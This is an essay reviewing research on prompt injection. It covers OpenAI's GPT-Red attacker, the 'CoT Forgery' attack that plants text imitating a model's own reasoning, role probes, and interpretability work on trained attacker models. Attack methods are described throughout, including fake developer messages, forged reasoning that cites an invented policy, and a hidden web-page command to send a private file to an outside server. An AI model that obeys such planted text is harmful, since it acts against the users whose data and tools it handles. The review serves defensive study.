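Prompt injection is possible because a language model reads everything as a single stream of text. Special markers show which parts are the developer's instructions, the user's request, web pages an agent has opened or the model's own earlier reasoning. Developers train models to follow an instruction hierarchy, in which a developer's instructions outrank a user's and the contents of a web page carry no authority. An injection succeeds when the model gives a piece of text more authority than its source should have. In a direct injection, the user tries to override the developer, whereas an indirect injection is placed in material that an agent reads while working for someone else.

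Wallace and colleagues trained GPT-Red on both kinds, and to a lesser extent on requests for forbidden content. They started from GPT-5.5, OpenAI's best model at the time, and used about as much computing power as the reinforcement learning of a recent GPT-5 model. Before writing an indirect injection, GPT-Red usually sees the user's latest message and the original version of the text it may change. It can test only a limited number of drafts, and sometimes sees everything the target wrote in response. It also learned to write short programs that test many variants of an attack at once.

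In early experiments with only one target, the attacker often converged on a small class of strategies. The researchers found that adding targets, especially ones that resisted different kinds of attack, encouraged it to look for weaknesses specific to each target.

Having many targets may not be enough to keep an attacker varied if it can't test its attacks first. Suppose attack A works 90% of the time against one target and 10% against another, attack B does the reverse, and attack C works 60% of the time against both. An attacker that faces only the first target will settle on A. An attacker that faces both equally often but can't tell them apart will settle on C, because A and B each average 50%. Only an attacker that can test its drafts benefits from keeping both A and B, since it can find out which target it faces and succeed 90% of the time.

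The nine-target comparison described earlier tested this. Attacks found for one model did not always work on the others, so Wallace and colleagues conclude that the attacker had learned to study each target and tailor its attacks.

This is plausible, but chance could produce a similar pattern. Suppose an attack works half the time against every model, and the researchers collect it because it worked once on the first. It will then fail half the time on each of the others. A fair test would compare the attack's success rate on the other models with its success rate over repeated tries on the original target. An attack can also fail on a new model because of its exact form, even though the strategy behind it would work, as happened when the ring attacker played other Go programs. The transfer results are therefore better evidence that GPT-Red's individual attacks were specialised than that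 the nine models had different underlying weaknesses.

### What the researchers found in the attacks

Early in training, the attacker mostly told the target to disregard its earlier instructions. Later it produced more elaborate attacks, including some that imitated reasoning. In the paper's main example, a planted search result contains what looks like the target's own reasoning, which cites an invented policy and concludes that a forbidden action is allowed. The target then refers to the passage as its own reasoning and carries out the action on simulated data.

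The order in which these strategies appeared is a poor guide to how serious they are. Simple overrides are common in text about prompt injection, so an untrained attacker is likely to try them first. Imitated reasoning came later, but GPT-5.1 resisted only 5.2% of a set of direct injections of this kind.

Wallace and colleagues describe the variety of GPT-Red's attacks as strong, based on what they call qualitative inspection. They did not systematically sort the attacks and count how many used each strategy at each stage. Tava's runs showed that reading alone can miss large differences in how often attackers use a strategy. Of the eight randomly chosen examples they print, at least three contain imitated reasoning and others look like routine software notices, but eight examples are too few to estimate each strategy's share of the attacks.

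Reading the attacks showed that some exploited the judge. In one direct-injection task, the developer's rules forbade emojis and symbols, and a program checked the reply. The attacker asked for an answer in Chinese, which made the program record a violation, although a developer who bans emojis probably doesn't mean to ban Chinese. Wallace and colleagues say their attackers commonly use ambiguous cases like this. A count of successes would include these cases as weaknesses in the target.

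Many of the other attacks misrepresent who is speaking. A simple override is often disguised as a message from the developer. The researchers also had GPT-Red attack an AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practising in a simulation, GPT-Red got the real agent to cut a price by posing as a trusted administrator. Imitated reasoning is presented as the target's own. These attacks could share a cause, but the researchers' reading of them can't establish that. Other attacks in the paper clearly need a different explanation, such as those that ask for output too intricate for the target to format correctly.

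### The same attack, devised by hand

In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) independently arrived at an attack that imitates a model's reasoning. They call it CoT Forgery, after "chain of thought", the reasoning a model writes before it answers. They designed it to test the theory that models recognise their own reasoning by how it sounds and pay little attention to the markers around it. If so, models should trust text that sounds like their reasoning wherever it comes from.

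For each of 313 harmful requests, another language model wrote a passage in the target's reasoning style that justified answering. The researchers added the passage to the request and sent both once, as an ordinary user message. The six targets, all OpenAI models, had complied with at most 4% of the requests when sent alone or with standard jailbreaks. With the forged reasoning, the three GPT-5 models complied with 17% to 52% of the requests, and the other three with more than 80%.

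The attack also worked on agents. Ye and colleagues asked an agent to summarise a web page that contained a hidden command to send a private file to an outside server. The command alone succeeded 26% of the time against one model and at most 2% against the others. With forged reasoning added, it succeeded 56% to 70% of the time. A language model judged the results, and other models used in its place gave identical verdicts on all 200 samples, so the result is unlikely to depend on one judge's mistakes.

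Two teams found the attack by very different routes, so it is unlikely to be an accident of GPT-Red's training run. Without modification, it also worked on models from developers other than OpenAI, succeeding on 92% of requests against GLM-4.6, 84% against Kimi-K2 and 74% against Minimax-M2. Ye and colleagues noticed that models from several developers reason in a similar style, which may be why the same forgeries work on them.

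The researchers then tested whether the forged reasoning works because its justifications, such as a cited policy, are convincing. They replaced these justifications with absurd ones, such as a rule that the request is acceptable if the user is wearing a green shirt. The absurd justifications succeeded 60% of the time, compared with 63% for plausible ones, so the quality of the argument hardly mattered.

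They then did the reverse, keeping the argument and changing the style. A language model rewrote each forgery in ordinary prose, without the clipped sentences and stock phrases of the target's reasoning. The average success rate fell from 61% to 10%, with a sharp drop for every model.

Together, these results support a causal claim that a cluster label could not support. Suppose an analyst had clustered GPT-Red's successes and named one group "imitated reasoning". That name would fit whether the invented policy persuaded the target, the long official-sounding passage distracted it, or the target mistook the passage for its own thoughts. These explanations predict different results when the argument gets worse or the style changes. The researchers made both changes, and the results fit the last explanation much better than persuasion.

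The rewrites in the style test may have changed more than style. The instructions asked for less repetition and less unusual terminology, which may also have made the passages less emphatic. Rewriting the forgeries in another equally forceful style, such as that of a legal notice, would have been a useful control.

### Measuring who the target thinks is speaking

To look for the mistake inside the network, Ye and colleagues built role probes. These read a model's activations at each word, or part of a word, and estimate which of five roles it belongs to: developer's instructions, user, reasoning, final answer or tool output. If h is the list of activations and wₖ and cₖ are weights learned for role k, a linear probe of this kind gives the probability of role k as

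P(k | h) = exp(wₖ·h + cₖ) / Σⱼ exp(wⱼ·h + cⱼ).

A text's Userness is the probability of the user role. The researchers define a reasoning score, CoTness, the same way.

The researchers trained the probe on 250 passages of ordinary web text, placing each one under all five role markers. Since the words were identical in every version, the probe could only learn how the markers change the activations. In real conversations, text marked as the user's also sounds like a user, and text marked as reasoning sounds like reasoning. A probe trained on them could score well by learning style alone, and the researchers would be unable to tell whether the network treated style and markers as the same thing.

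They then applied the probe to a conversation about growing tomatoes. With the correct markers, the model's reasoning had an average reasoning score of 85%, while the user's and the assistant's words scored 5% or less. When they removed every marker, the reasoning still scored 83%. When they marked the whole conversation as coming from the user, the reasoning scored 85% again, and its user score was 2%. The probe was responding almost entirely to style, even though it had learned only the effect of markers.

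The pattern held in four open models and 200 conversations. When the researchers marked users' messages as tool output, as in an indirect injection, the messages still had user scores of 76% to 88% and tool scores below 20%.

Ye and colleagues conclude that the boundary between roles doesn't exist in the network's representation. This goes a little further than the evidence supports. The probe shows that style and markers move the activations in the same direction, and that style usually moves them more. The network could still record the true marker elsewhere, in a form this probe doesn't detect.

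The forged passages in the attacks had an average reasoning score of 79%, higher than the 68% for the model's real reasoning. The researchers also removed elements of the style separately. The table shows the results in order of reasoning score.

| Change to the forged reasoning | Reasoning score | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79% | 61% |
| Pronouns changed | 75% | 58% |
| One characteristic phrase replaced | 65% | 42% |
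| Five characteristic phrases replaced | 60% | 42% |
| Sentence structure made ordinary | 42% | 26% |
| All style markers removed | 20% | 10% |

The attack's success rate never rises as the reasoning score falls, and replacing a single two-word phrase cut it by 19 percentage points. The exact figures need some caution, because the paper presents them as results for gpt-oss-20b alone but elsewhere reports that the unmodified attack succeeded on more than 80% of requests against that model, so the order of the rows is more informative than the size of any one step.

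### Predicting which attacks will succeed

If role confusion causes these failures, it should predict them before the target writes anything. Ye and colleagues grouped the 626 original and rewritten forgeries by reasoning score. Attacks succeeded 9% of the time in the lowest-scoring group and 90% of the time in the highest.

They also tested ordinary indirect injections, which contain no imitated reasoning. The command was always to send a file to an outside server, but the researchers placed it in 212 templates, some of which claimed the text came from the user. They measured the user score of only the command, not the template or the rest of the web page. Across 1,000 attempts, the success rate rose from 2% in the group with the lowest user scores to 70% in the group with the highest.

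This test is valuable because it uses a different cue. Style changed the role score in the forgeries, while a plain statement about the source changed it in the agent attacks. Templates that claimed to come from the user were 24% of the total but made up all of the top 5% by user score. Clustering the attacks by wording would probably have separated the two sets, but the role probe suggests that they work in a similar way.

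The 1,000 attempts are not fully independent, because each template appears about five times on average. A template that claims to speak for the user might raise the user score and separately give the agent a reason to obey. Higher user scores still predicted success after the researchers controlled for the role each template claimed, so the claim alone doesn't explain the pattern. But some other feature of the templates could affect both the user score and the attack's success.

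### Changing the role signal directly

All of these experiments changed the text and observed the result. A change in wording affects everything the target computes from it, so it could alter both the role score and the outcome without one causing the other. Ruling this out requires changing the role signal inside the network while keeping the text the same.

In *CounterSteer*, Russinovich (2026) tried this at Microsoft while developing a defence against indirect injection. The method shifts the model's activations by a fixed amount in a chosen direction wherever it reads tool output. On gpt-oss-20b, a shift along the direction that separates user text from tool text changed how often attacks succeeded. A comparable shift on Qwen3-30B had no such effect. User scores also predicted attack success on gpt-oss-20b, at all 12 layers examined, but not on Qwen3-30B. Russinovich therefore calls the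 role signal a correlate that depends on the model.

A Qwen3-30B model was also one of the four in which Ye and colleagues had found that style outweighs markers, so a model can apparently confuse roles by this measure without that confusion determining whether it obeys an injection. Russinovich did find a direction that worked on Qwen3-30B, computed from the model's behaviour by comparing injections it had followed with injections it had resisted.

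*Readable Before Actionable* (Yu, Xing and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap between what a probe can read and what controls the model. The researchers gave models the same command either as an instruction to carry out or as part of a note to summarise. They measured how well a probe could tell the two apart by its AUROC, the probability that it scores a random example of one kind higher than a random example of the other (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). The probe reached about 0.92 in two models, even when the researchers reversed the link between quotation marks and the command's role after training the probe. A classifier given only surface features such as length and punctuation reached 0.51.

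The researchers then used the direction that separates instructions from data to change a model's behaviour. In a simple choice between two tools, replacing only the part of the activations along this direction changed the choice in 82% to 98% of cases at later layers, but never at the earlier layers they tested. In simulated attacks on an agent that used Slack, however, editing along the same direction left the attack success rate close to its starting value of 34.6%. Editing along a direction computed from successful and failed attacks in that setting reduced the rate to 21.2%.

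Even these more effective directions were specific to their setting. One that Yu and colleagues learned from ordinary tool outputs reduced the success rate of attacks through those outputs from 85.2% to 15.4%, but it did little against attacks through Slack messages or the agent's stored memory. If a single internal judgment about roles controlled all of these failures, one direction should have worked in all three settings.

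Russinovich's results also suggest that prompt injection covers more than one kind of failure. Some attacks make the agent use a tool it shouldn't, while others change only a detail of the tool call, such as where an email goes. For the second kind, probes on the planted text predicted the outcome no better than chance (0.53), but probes at the point where the model wrote the altered detail reached 0.82 to 0.90. The outcome seems to be determined later, after the model copies the planted instruction into its own reasoning. The defence largely stopped attacks of the first kind, but a search for new wordings still got past it in 13 of 18 samples of the second kind.

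These results don't refute Ye and colleagues' explanation of forged reasoning, because neither study changed the reasoning score during an attack that imitates reasoning. Russinovich edited the difference between user and tool text, and Yu and colleagues edited the difference between instructions and data. The most direct test of the explanation would be to lower the reasoning score without changing the words and check whether the target stops trusting them.

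### A re-test against harmless text

*Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (Gupta and Tembey, October 2026) compared role probes with four other ways of detecting injections from a model's internal state. The comparison used 2,000 attacks on each of two newer open models, one from the Qwen family and one from Google's Gemma family. It also used 1,000 harmless prompts in exactly the same format, because a change of format alone can alter the activations.

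The researchers report two AUROC scores for each method, one for distinguishing successful attacks from the harmless prompts and one for distinguishing unsuccessful attacks from the same prompts. The table shows three of the five methods.

| Method and model | Successful attacks | Unsuccessful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Role probe, Qwen | 0.822 | 0.631 |
| Role probe, Gemma | 0.802 | 0.757 |
| Attention to the planted text, Qwen | 0.949 | 0.691 |
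| Attention to the planted text, Gemma | 0.887 | 0.636 |
| Probe trained to detect any injection, Qwen | 0.637 | 0.898 |
| Probe trained to detect any injection, Gemma | 0.821 | 0.980 |

The 0.822 means that a randomly chosen successful attack on Qwen has a higher role score than a randomly chosen harmless prompt 82% of the time. For an unsuccessful attack, the figure is 63%. These figures are not attack success rates, and they don't directly compare successful attacks with unsuccessful ones. But the gap between them shows that successful attacks tend to rank higher against the same harmless prompts, as role confusion predicts.

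But the role score would not detect attacks reliably on its own, since a harmless prompt scores higher than a successful attack nearly one time in five. Comparing the model's attention to the planted text with its attention to the user's task separated successful attacks from harmless prompts better on both models. Role confusion may contribute to successful attacks even if it isn't the best sign of them.

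The Gemma result is also weaker than it looks. To make the test harder, Gupta and Tembey replaced some failed attacks with modified versions that succeeded. The modification presented the planted instruction as authoritative, which could raise the role score by itself. Modified attacks made up 53 of the 800 successes on Qwen and 234 of the 569 on Gemma. If every modified attack outscored every harmless prompt, the remaining successes would have a score of about 0.81 on Qwen, well above the 0.631 for failures, but about 0.66 on Gemma, below the 0.757 for failures. The modifications could therefore explain the whole gap between successes and failures on Gemma, but not on Qwen.

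The study is also what Gupta and Tembey call an exploratory adaptation, not a direct replication. Ye and colleagues measured how much planted text in tool output resembled a user's text. Gupta and Tembey put the planted text in a user message and measured how much it resembled the developer's instructions. Their results support the general idea that successful attacks tend to look more authoritative inside the network, but they can't confirm or overturn the rise from 2% to 70%.

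The last two rows of the table show that the probe that detects any injection scored higher on attacks that failed. An obvious injection may be easy for the probe to detect and easy for the model to reject. A model could therefore become much more resistant by learning to recognise injections, even if it still confuses roles.

### Did training on the attacks repair the weakness?

Ye and colleagues expected developers to respond this way, and predicted that further safety training would teach models to recognise forged reasoning as a known trick, but that models would still confuse a text's style with its source. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 is a partial test of this prediction because Wallace and colleagues trained it on attacks from GPT-Red, and the table shows the results.

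| Test | Result for GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|
| Stronger attacks, new datasets and coding tasks, all kept out of training | Resisted between 50% and 89% |
| New attacks by GPT-Red in an exercise kept out of training | Under 4% of attempts succeeded |
| Attacks that people wrote for a 2025 competition | Resisted all of them, after correction of one grading error |
| Direct injections with imitated reasoning | Resisted 95.9%, compared with 5.2% for GPT-5.1 |

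The first row reports a demanding test. The researchers ranked GPT-Red's attacks by success rate, trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and tested it on the stronger half. They also excluded from training one dataset from each type of task and everything involving coding agents. The results show that what GPT-5.6 learned carried over to stronger attacks and unfamiliar tasks. But between 11% and about half of the attacks in these tests still succeeded, so the training did not remove the weakness.

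The exercise in the second row gives a more favourable figure partly because GPT-Red had to write new attacks and the rate is an average over its attempts. If each attempt had an independent 4% chance of success, an attacker would need only 17 attempts for an even chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts at the same task aren't independent, so the true number could be much higher or lower. However, OpenAI ran the exercise without the additional safeguards its models have in ordinary use.

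The improvement on imitated reasoning is the largest but also the least surprising, because the test attacks came from an attacker that had specialised in this strategy and GPT-5.6 had trained on many of GPT-Red's attacks. The comparison between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.6 also can't isolate the effect of GPT-Red, because OpenAI had used earlier versions of it in training since GPT-5.2 and changed much else between the two models. A smaller experiment gives better evidence that trained attackers help. When the researchers trained the same small model against different attackers, it became most robust against unfamiliar direct injections if the attacker was learning too.

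None of these results shows whether GPT-5.6 now identifies the source of a text correctly or has learned what attacks tend to look like. In several printed examples, GPT-5.6 writes in its reasoning that a web page or tool result contains a malicious injection and that it should ignore the injection. These examples show that it can at least name the source correctly after reading the text, but not how the network represented the text while reading it, or whether it would detect an imitation that looked less like an attack.

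OpenAI could test this by running role probes on models from before and after the training. If the training fixed the cause, imitated reasoning in a web page should now have a high tool score, and so should imitations of other roles that were not in GPT-5.6's training. If the model has only learned to recognise attacks, the role scores will be about the same as before, and the model may treat harmless text that sounds like reasoning as a possible attack.

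Another test is to train an attacker against the repaired model. GPT-Red could adjust its drafts to GPT-5.6 during the exercise, but its training had used targets only up to GPT-5.5. In Go, repairs that held off the original attacker repeatedly failed once researchers trained it further. GPT-Red's rate of below 4% is therefore an optimistic estimate of how well GPT-5.6 would resist an attacker trained against it. Outside researchers can't run this test with GPT-Red because OpenAI has kept it in-house, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI built GPT-Red to hack its own AI, and hid it*.

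GPT-Red has continued to find new attacks, including prompt injections that copy themselves, which OpenAI disclosed on September 25, 2026 (Cross, 2026, *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections*). In simulations, an agent that read one copied it into its own emails and files, where other agents could read it. OpenAI saw no effects outside the simulations and plans to train future models against this behaviour.

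This discovery doesn't prove that the earlier repair failed, because the fact that an agent copied an injection doesn't reveal why it obeyed. The injections could rely on the same confusion about who is speaking, or on a separate weakness. Researchers could find out which by keeping the command to copy the text and changing only the cues about its source, as Ye and colleagues did with the command to send a file.

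## Looking inside the attacker's network

Researchers could read the attacker's activations, as role probes do with the target's. The attacker's network may contain information that its attacks don't reveal, such as a prediction of whether an attack is about to succeed. It may also retain strategies that training has made too rare to sample.

No published study appears to have examined the internals of a language model trained with reinforcement learning to attack. The closest is *Unveiling the Black Box* (2025), which studies agents trained to break into simulated computer networks and links changes during learning to how the agents attack. Most of the evidence therefore comes from other kinds of model, and it shows what interpretability tools can do rather than what they would find in an attacker.

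### Rare strategies and hidden forecasts

With an attacker's weights, researchers can calculate the probability that it would write any given text, including one it would never produce in a million samples. This needs no special tool. Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft left their attackers' original weights unchanged and trained only an adapter, so switching the adapter off restores the untrained attacker. Calculating the same attack's probability with the adapter on and off gives its growth factor, as defined in the first section, without having to sample until a rare strategy appears. Small changes compound over a long text, so if training makes each word of a 100-word attack 2% more likely, the whole attack becomes about seven times as likely.

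The result covers only the wordings that someone thought to test. If the attacker reasons before it writes, its probability of writing an attack also depends on that reasoning, so researchers would have to average over many samples of the reasoning.

An attacker's forecasts of success are harder to read. The Go attacker's network predicted the winner because it was trained to. Some language-model attackers are trained with PPO, an older algorithm that also trains a second network, called a critic, to predict the reward. GRPO has no critic, but researchers could train a probe on a GRPO attacker's activations at the end of each attack to predict whether the target will comply. The probe might succeed by recognising easy goals. To show that training taught the attacker something about its target, the probe would have to outperform one fitted to the attacker before training, and its advantage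 should shrink when another model replaces the target.

### Comparing a network with its earlier self

Model diffing looks for what training changed by running the same text through a network's earlier and later versions and comparing the activations. The raw difference is a list of thousands of numbers, so researchers often use a sparse dictionary to break it into parts. The dictionary is a large set of directions, called features, and it describes each activation as a sum of only a few of them:

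x ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + …,

where dᵢ is a feature's direction and zᵢ, which is usually zero, is its strength. To interpret a feature, researchers read the texts in which it is strongest. They can also add its direction to the activations while the model writes, which is called steering, and see what changes.

A crosscoder is a single dictionary of features shared by two models. Each feature has one strength but two directions, one per model. If a feature's direction has length 3 in the trained model and 1 in the original, the trained model has 75% of the total length, so the feature is mostly specific to that model. A feature that matters equally to both models has the same length in each, so the trained model's share is 50%.

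Ordinary crosscoders often miss the effects of narrow training because they can use only a few features at a time and learn by reducing their total error. A feature shared by both models that appears in one sentence in ten reduces that error far more than a new one that appears in one in a thousand, even if the new one controls the behaviour the researchers care about.

Delta-Crosscoder, which Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Delta-Crosscoder*, adds a penalty to correct this. If a is the original model's activation and b is the trained model's, the penalty is

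‖(b − a) − (W_trained − W_original) z‖²,

where each W contains one model's directions. The penalty is small only when the features account for the difference between the models. The researchers set aside a fifth of the dictionary for features that both models share, and leave those features out of this calculation. The remaining features then have to explain the difference. To make the difference easier to detect, each model also answers 100,000 ordinary prompts, and both models read all the answers.

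### Ten models with known changes

Kassem and colleagues tested the method on ten models that other researchers had deliberately altered. For each one, they examined the three features most specific to the altered model.

| What training changed | Models | What the main features did |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in a false story | 2 | Made the model bring up the story unprompted |
| Hinting at a secret word | 1 | One made the model cautious, another made it speak in riddles |
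| Giving harmful advice | 6 | One increased harmful advice, another controlled refusals |
| A liking for cats, learned from lists of numbers | 1 | Had little effect unless the question was about animals |

A method counted as successful on a model when both steering and the strongest examples fitted the known change. Delta-Crosscoder succeeded on all ten models, and the best older crosscoder succeeded on six. Two other versions succeeded on four or five (the paper gives both figures for one of them).

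Some of the ten successes are more convincing than others. With the cat model, steering had weak and inconsistent effects on unrelated prompts. The researchers also knew what they were looking for, but they ran a blind test in which GPT-5.2 guessed each model's training from a feature's strongest examples and two steered answers. It usually identified at least the general topic.

To check for false alarms, the team compared two identical copies of a Llama model. Every feature scored between 49.2% and 50.6%, so none looked specific to either copy. This test is easy because identical models have identical activations on the same text, leaving no difference to misinterpret. A harder test would compare two models that differ only through some broad, harmless training.

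Narrow training can leave traces visible even without a dictionary. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) studied 33 altered models of the same four kinds. They averaged the difference in activations over the first five tokens (words or parts of words) of 10,000 random web texts. When they added this average back while a model wrote, the text resembled the model's training data. An AI agent that could see these results and ask the model up to five questions identified the broad aim of the training for 91% of the models. An agent that could only chat with the model identified it for 39%, even with 50 questions.

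The traces seem to come from overfitting to the topic that every training example shared. When Minder and colleagues removed the average difference from the activations, the models did worse on their training data, and two of the three models tested did better on unrelated text. The traces also faded when the researchers mixed unrelated data into the training set. When it made up half the set, the agent no longer reliably identified even the topic. Ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects, left little or no trace.

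### How a trained attacker differs

An attacker with a small adapter resembles these models in some ways. Bullwinkel and colleagues used adapters of rank 64, so the change to each weight matrix is the product of two thin matrices that share a dimension of 64. For a matrix with 4,000 rows and columns, the adapter has 512,000 adjustable numbers instead of 16 million. The training is also narrow, since every example is an attack and most of the later ones in that study told a similar kind of story. Uniformity of this sort left readable traces in the 33 models.

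A small adapter can still change the network in complex ways, because the team put one on every linear layer in each block and their effects can combine. An attacker also attacks only when its instructions ask it to, so comparing the two versions on random web text may reveal little. Researchers should compare them while both are reading an attack goal.

The biggest difference is the training method. The models in both diffing studies learned by imitating fixed texts, while an attacker learns from rewards for its own attempts. In *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) trained copies of the same models both ways on the same mathematics data. Imitation quickly produced many features specific to the trained model, which then changed little. Reinforcement learning produced fewer and weaker ones, and the 50 most distinctive features at one checkpoint had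 almost nothing in common with those at the next until late in training. This turnover is less certain than the difference in number, because the researchers built a separate dictionary for each checkpoint and warn that separate dictionaries may not line up.

If attackers change in the same way, ranking features by how specific they are to the trained model could miss the features that matter. Shi and colleagues had more success ranking features by how much stronger they were in the trained model than in the original, using questions that only the trained model answered correctly. Switching off 50 of these features in one model made it lose between 14% and 46% of the correct answers it had gained, depending on the test. An analyst could do the same with goals that only the trained attacker achieves. The results also suggest that reinforcement learning mostly changes how strongly a network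 uses features it already had. An attacker that has narrowed to one strategy may therefore still have the others, and steering might bring them back without retraining.

*Localizing RL-Induced Tool Use to a Single Crosscoder Feature* (Shportko, Bhokare and colleagues, 2026) provides some direct evidence that diffing works after reinforcement learning. It compared a small model with a version that reinforcement learning had taught to use software tools. Strengthening one feature raised the share of prompts on which the model named a correct tool by 65 percentage points. This was the best of many settings, each tested on 40 prompts, so the true gain is probably smaller. The most distinctive features responded to the template of a tool request, not to a general idea of using tools. In an attacker, the equivalent might be a feature for a stock opening, which could be as incidental as the common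 opening in Tava's runs.

A diff would also show that the attacker is no longer reluctant to attack, just as it picked up refusals in the models that gave harmful advice. Comparing the attacker with an uncensored copy of the same model should remove much of this effect. Bullwinkel and colleagues had an uncensored copy of Qwen2.5-14B, and it attacked no better than the original in single-message attacks. The remaining differences between the trained attacker and the uncensored copy are therefore more likely to reflect skill at attacking.

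GPT-Red would be much harder to study this way. Wallace and colleagues mixed other tasks into its training to preserve abilities such as following instructions and working with code, and Minder and colleagues found that mixing in unrelated data hides the traces.

### Which episodes taught the strategy

Another way to explain a trained network is to find the training episodes that shaped it. Shu, Zhang and Hullman (2026), in *Learning from the Right Rollouts*, score each episode by how well its effect on the weights agrees with a set of good examples:

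score = ∇L(episode) · ∇L(good examples).

Here L is the training loss, and its gradient ∇L lists how the loss would change with each weight. A positive score means that a small update on the episode should also make the good examples more likely. Shu and colleagues discarded episodes with negative scores while training models on mathematics, physics and everyday reasoning. The models did better than with ordinary training or with half the episodes discarded at random, so the scores contain useful information.

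The team then used a sparse dictionary to describe the episodes. Those with positive scores tended to show explicit, step-by-step arithmetic, while those with negative scores contained shortcuts and inconsistent logic. The dictionary worked on embeddings of the episodes' text, so it describes the text of the influential episodes, not what the network represented.

For an attacker, the good examples could be attacks that use one strategy, such as hypothetical framing. The scores would then estimate which early episodes made the attacker more likely to use that strategy. This could help explain why hypothetical framing dominated some of Tava's runs much more than others.

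These scores can be misleading, however. In *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, Nautiyal (2026) gave a small model extra reward, early in training, for answering one nonsense word with another, so that the cause of the behavior was known. Several attribution methods picked out the responsible episodes at more than four times the chance rate, but ranking training steps by the size of their gradient did as well or better in two of three runs. GRPO learns only when rewards within a group differ, and the planted bonus created such differences, so large gradients identified only the steps at which the model was learning. Scores for individual episodes were also unstable. One method scored 0.62 at telling episodes with the planted word from those without it, where 0.5 is chance, but only 0.53 on a fresh sample from the same model. The gradient of the planted word alone gave a clearer signal in all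 three runs. Scoring the opening of an attack separately from the rest might therefore work better than scoring the whole text.

Another problem is that an early success changes which attacks the attacker tries next. *BXRL* (2026) points out that a method of this kind measures an episode's effect only on the current update and misses its effect on the data collected later. *D'BEAST* (2026), a study of driving agents, replays a recorded training run exactly with chosen updates removed, instead of estimating their effect. But the record is fixed, so the replay can't show what the agent would have tried without those updates.

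The most convincing check is to remove the episodes and train again. In a closely matched earlier experiment, Nautiyal found that removing the rewarded episodes reduced the planted behaviour by 15 to 35 percentage points, while removing the same number at random had no effect. Retraining is practical for runs as short as Tava's, though each version would need several runs to account for differences between seeds.

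### What the attacker writes before it attacks

Some attackers write out their reasoning first, which looks like an easy way to learn what they have picked up about a target. But Bullwinkel and colleagues reward one of their attackers partly for how this reasoning reads. GPT-4.1 rates it from 0 to 10 for commitment to the attack (m), conciseness (n) and faithfulness to the goal (f), and the reward is

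m(n + f)/200.

Without this reward, the attacker, Qwen3.5-9B, often identified the task as adversarial and refused it, or wrote long, unfocused reasoning. Because the reward is multiplied by m, reasoning that ends in refusal gets no reward. The reward was near zero at first, but after about ten updates the attacker had largely stopped censoring itself. Its success rate rose from 0% to 79% on one set of goals and from 0.5% to 71% on another.

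The reasoning is good evidence of this change because the attacks changed too. It is much weaker evidence of what the attacker has learned about the target, since the formula doesn't reward accuracy. Committed reasoning that stays on the goal scores 1.0 if it is as concise as possible, but only 0.7 if weighing other strategies lowers its conciseness score to 4. Training therefore discourages the attacker from writing down the alternatives and doubts that an analyst would most like to see, so their absence doesn't show that the attacker has none.

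Reasoning can be a poor guide even when no one rewards its style. Shu and colleagues studied models rewarded only for their answers and found many correct answers that followed from faulty or meaningless steps. They judged the reasoning by its logic and didn't test whether it had produced the answer. A direct test for an attacker would be to edit its reasoning, for instance by reversing one claim about the target, and let it continue. If it still wrote the same attack, the claim didn't influence that attack.

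Asking the attacker for beliefs that researchers can check would also help. In *Playing Along* (2026), the researchers instruct the attacker to state at every turn what it believes the target's secret information is, and to reflect on what it has learned from the replies. They know the secret, so they can tell whether the belief is right. An attacker could also estimate its chance of success before sending each attack, and researchers could compare the estimates with the results. They would have to leave the estimates out of the reward, or reward only their accuracy.

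### Showing the attacker the target's activations

Researchers have also connected the two networks for a different purpose. In *Red Teaming with Mind Reading*, Casper, Killian and colleagues (2022) trained attackers that had access to the target's internals during play. Their main test was a simulated football game against 20 separately trained targets. Some attackers observed only the pitch. Others also received the target's probabilities for its next action and its forecast of its own reward, the activations in its last layer, or all of these.

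Every kind of inside information helped the attackers. Those that saw activations did best, and after 5 million training steps they played as well as ordinary attackers did after 50 million. Seeing activations also helped in a second test, where the attacker could read and directly alter GPT-2's activations to make it write offensive text.

These experiments measured how much the information helped the attacker, but not what it revealed about the target. The activations helped more than the action probabilities and the forecast did, so they must have provided something extra. That could have been the target's plans for the next few moves, which would give the attacker an advantage even if the target had no particular weakness. To find out what it was, researchers could hide parts of the activations from a trained attacker and see which parts it needs. If it relied on a few features of the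 target, those features would be good places to look for the cause of the failures.

### Knowing what works without knowing why

A complete account of an attacker's network might still not explain why the target fails. The reward depends only on whether an attack succeeds, so an attacker that has learned to write a certain kind of story can do as well as one that also represents why such stories work. The template features in the tool-using model suggest that training can teach a model only surface patterns. The Go attacker beat KataGo but lost to beginners, which shows that an attack can work without much general understanding.

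This objection is strongest for an attacker that always does much the same thing. An attacker that tests drafts and then adapts to its target has to carry some information about that target from the drafts to the final attack. Researchers could look for it by inserting activations from a run against one target into a run against another. If the attacker then switched to the strategy that suits the first target, the activations would contain something about how the targets differ. This might only be a record of which draft had failed, but the final attack doesn't show even that.

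The attacker can help researchers find out why an attack works even if its network doesn't represent the reason. If a feature controls a strategy, researchers can strengthen or weaken that feature to produce pairs of attacks that differ mainly in their use of the strategy. They could send each pair to the target to see whether the difference matters, then use probes on the target to look for the reason, as Ye and colleagues did after changing the style of forged reasoning.

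Researchers could test the whole approach by planting a weakness. They would train a small target to fail only when a request has some unusual property, then train several attackers against it without disclosing the property. A second team would try to identify the property from the attackers' networks alone, and a third team would try from the attacks alone. Comparing the two teams' answers would show whether examining the networks had helped.
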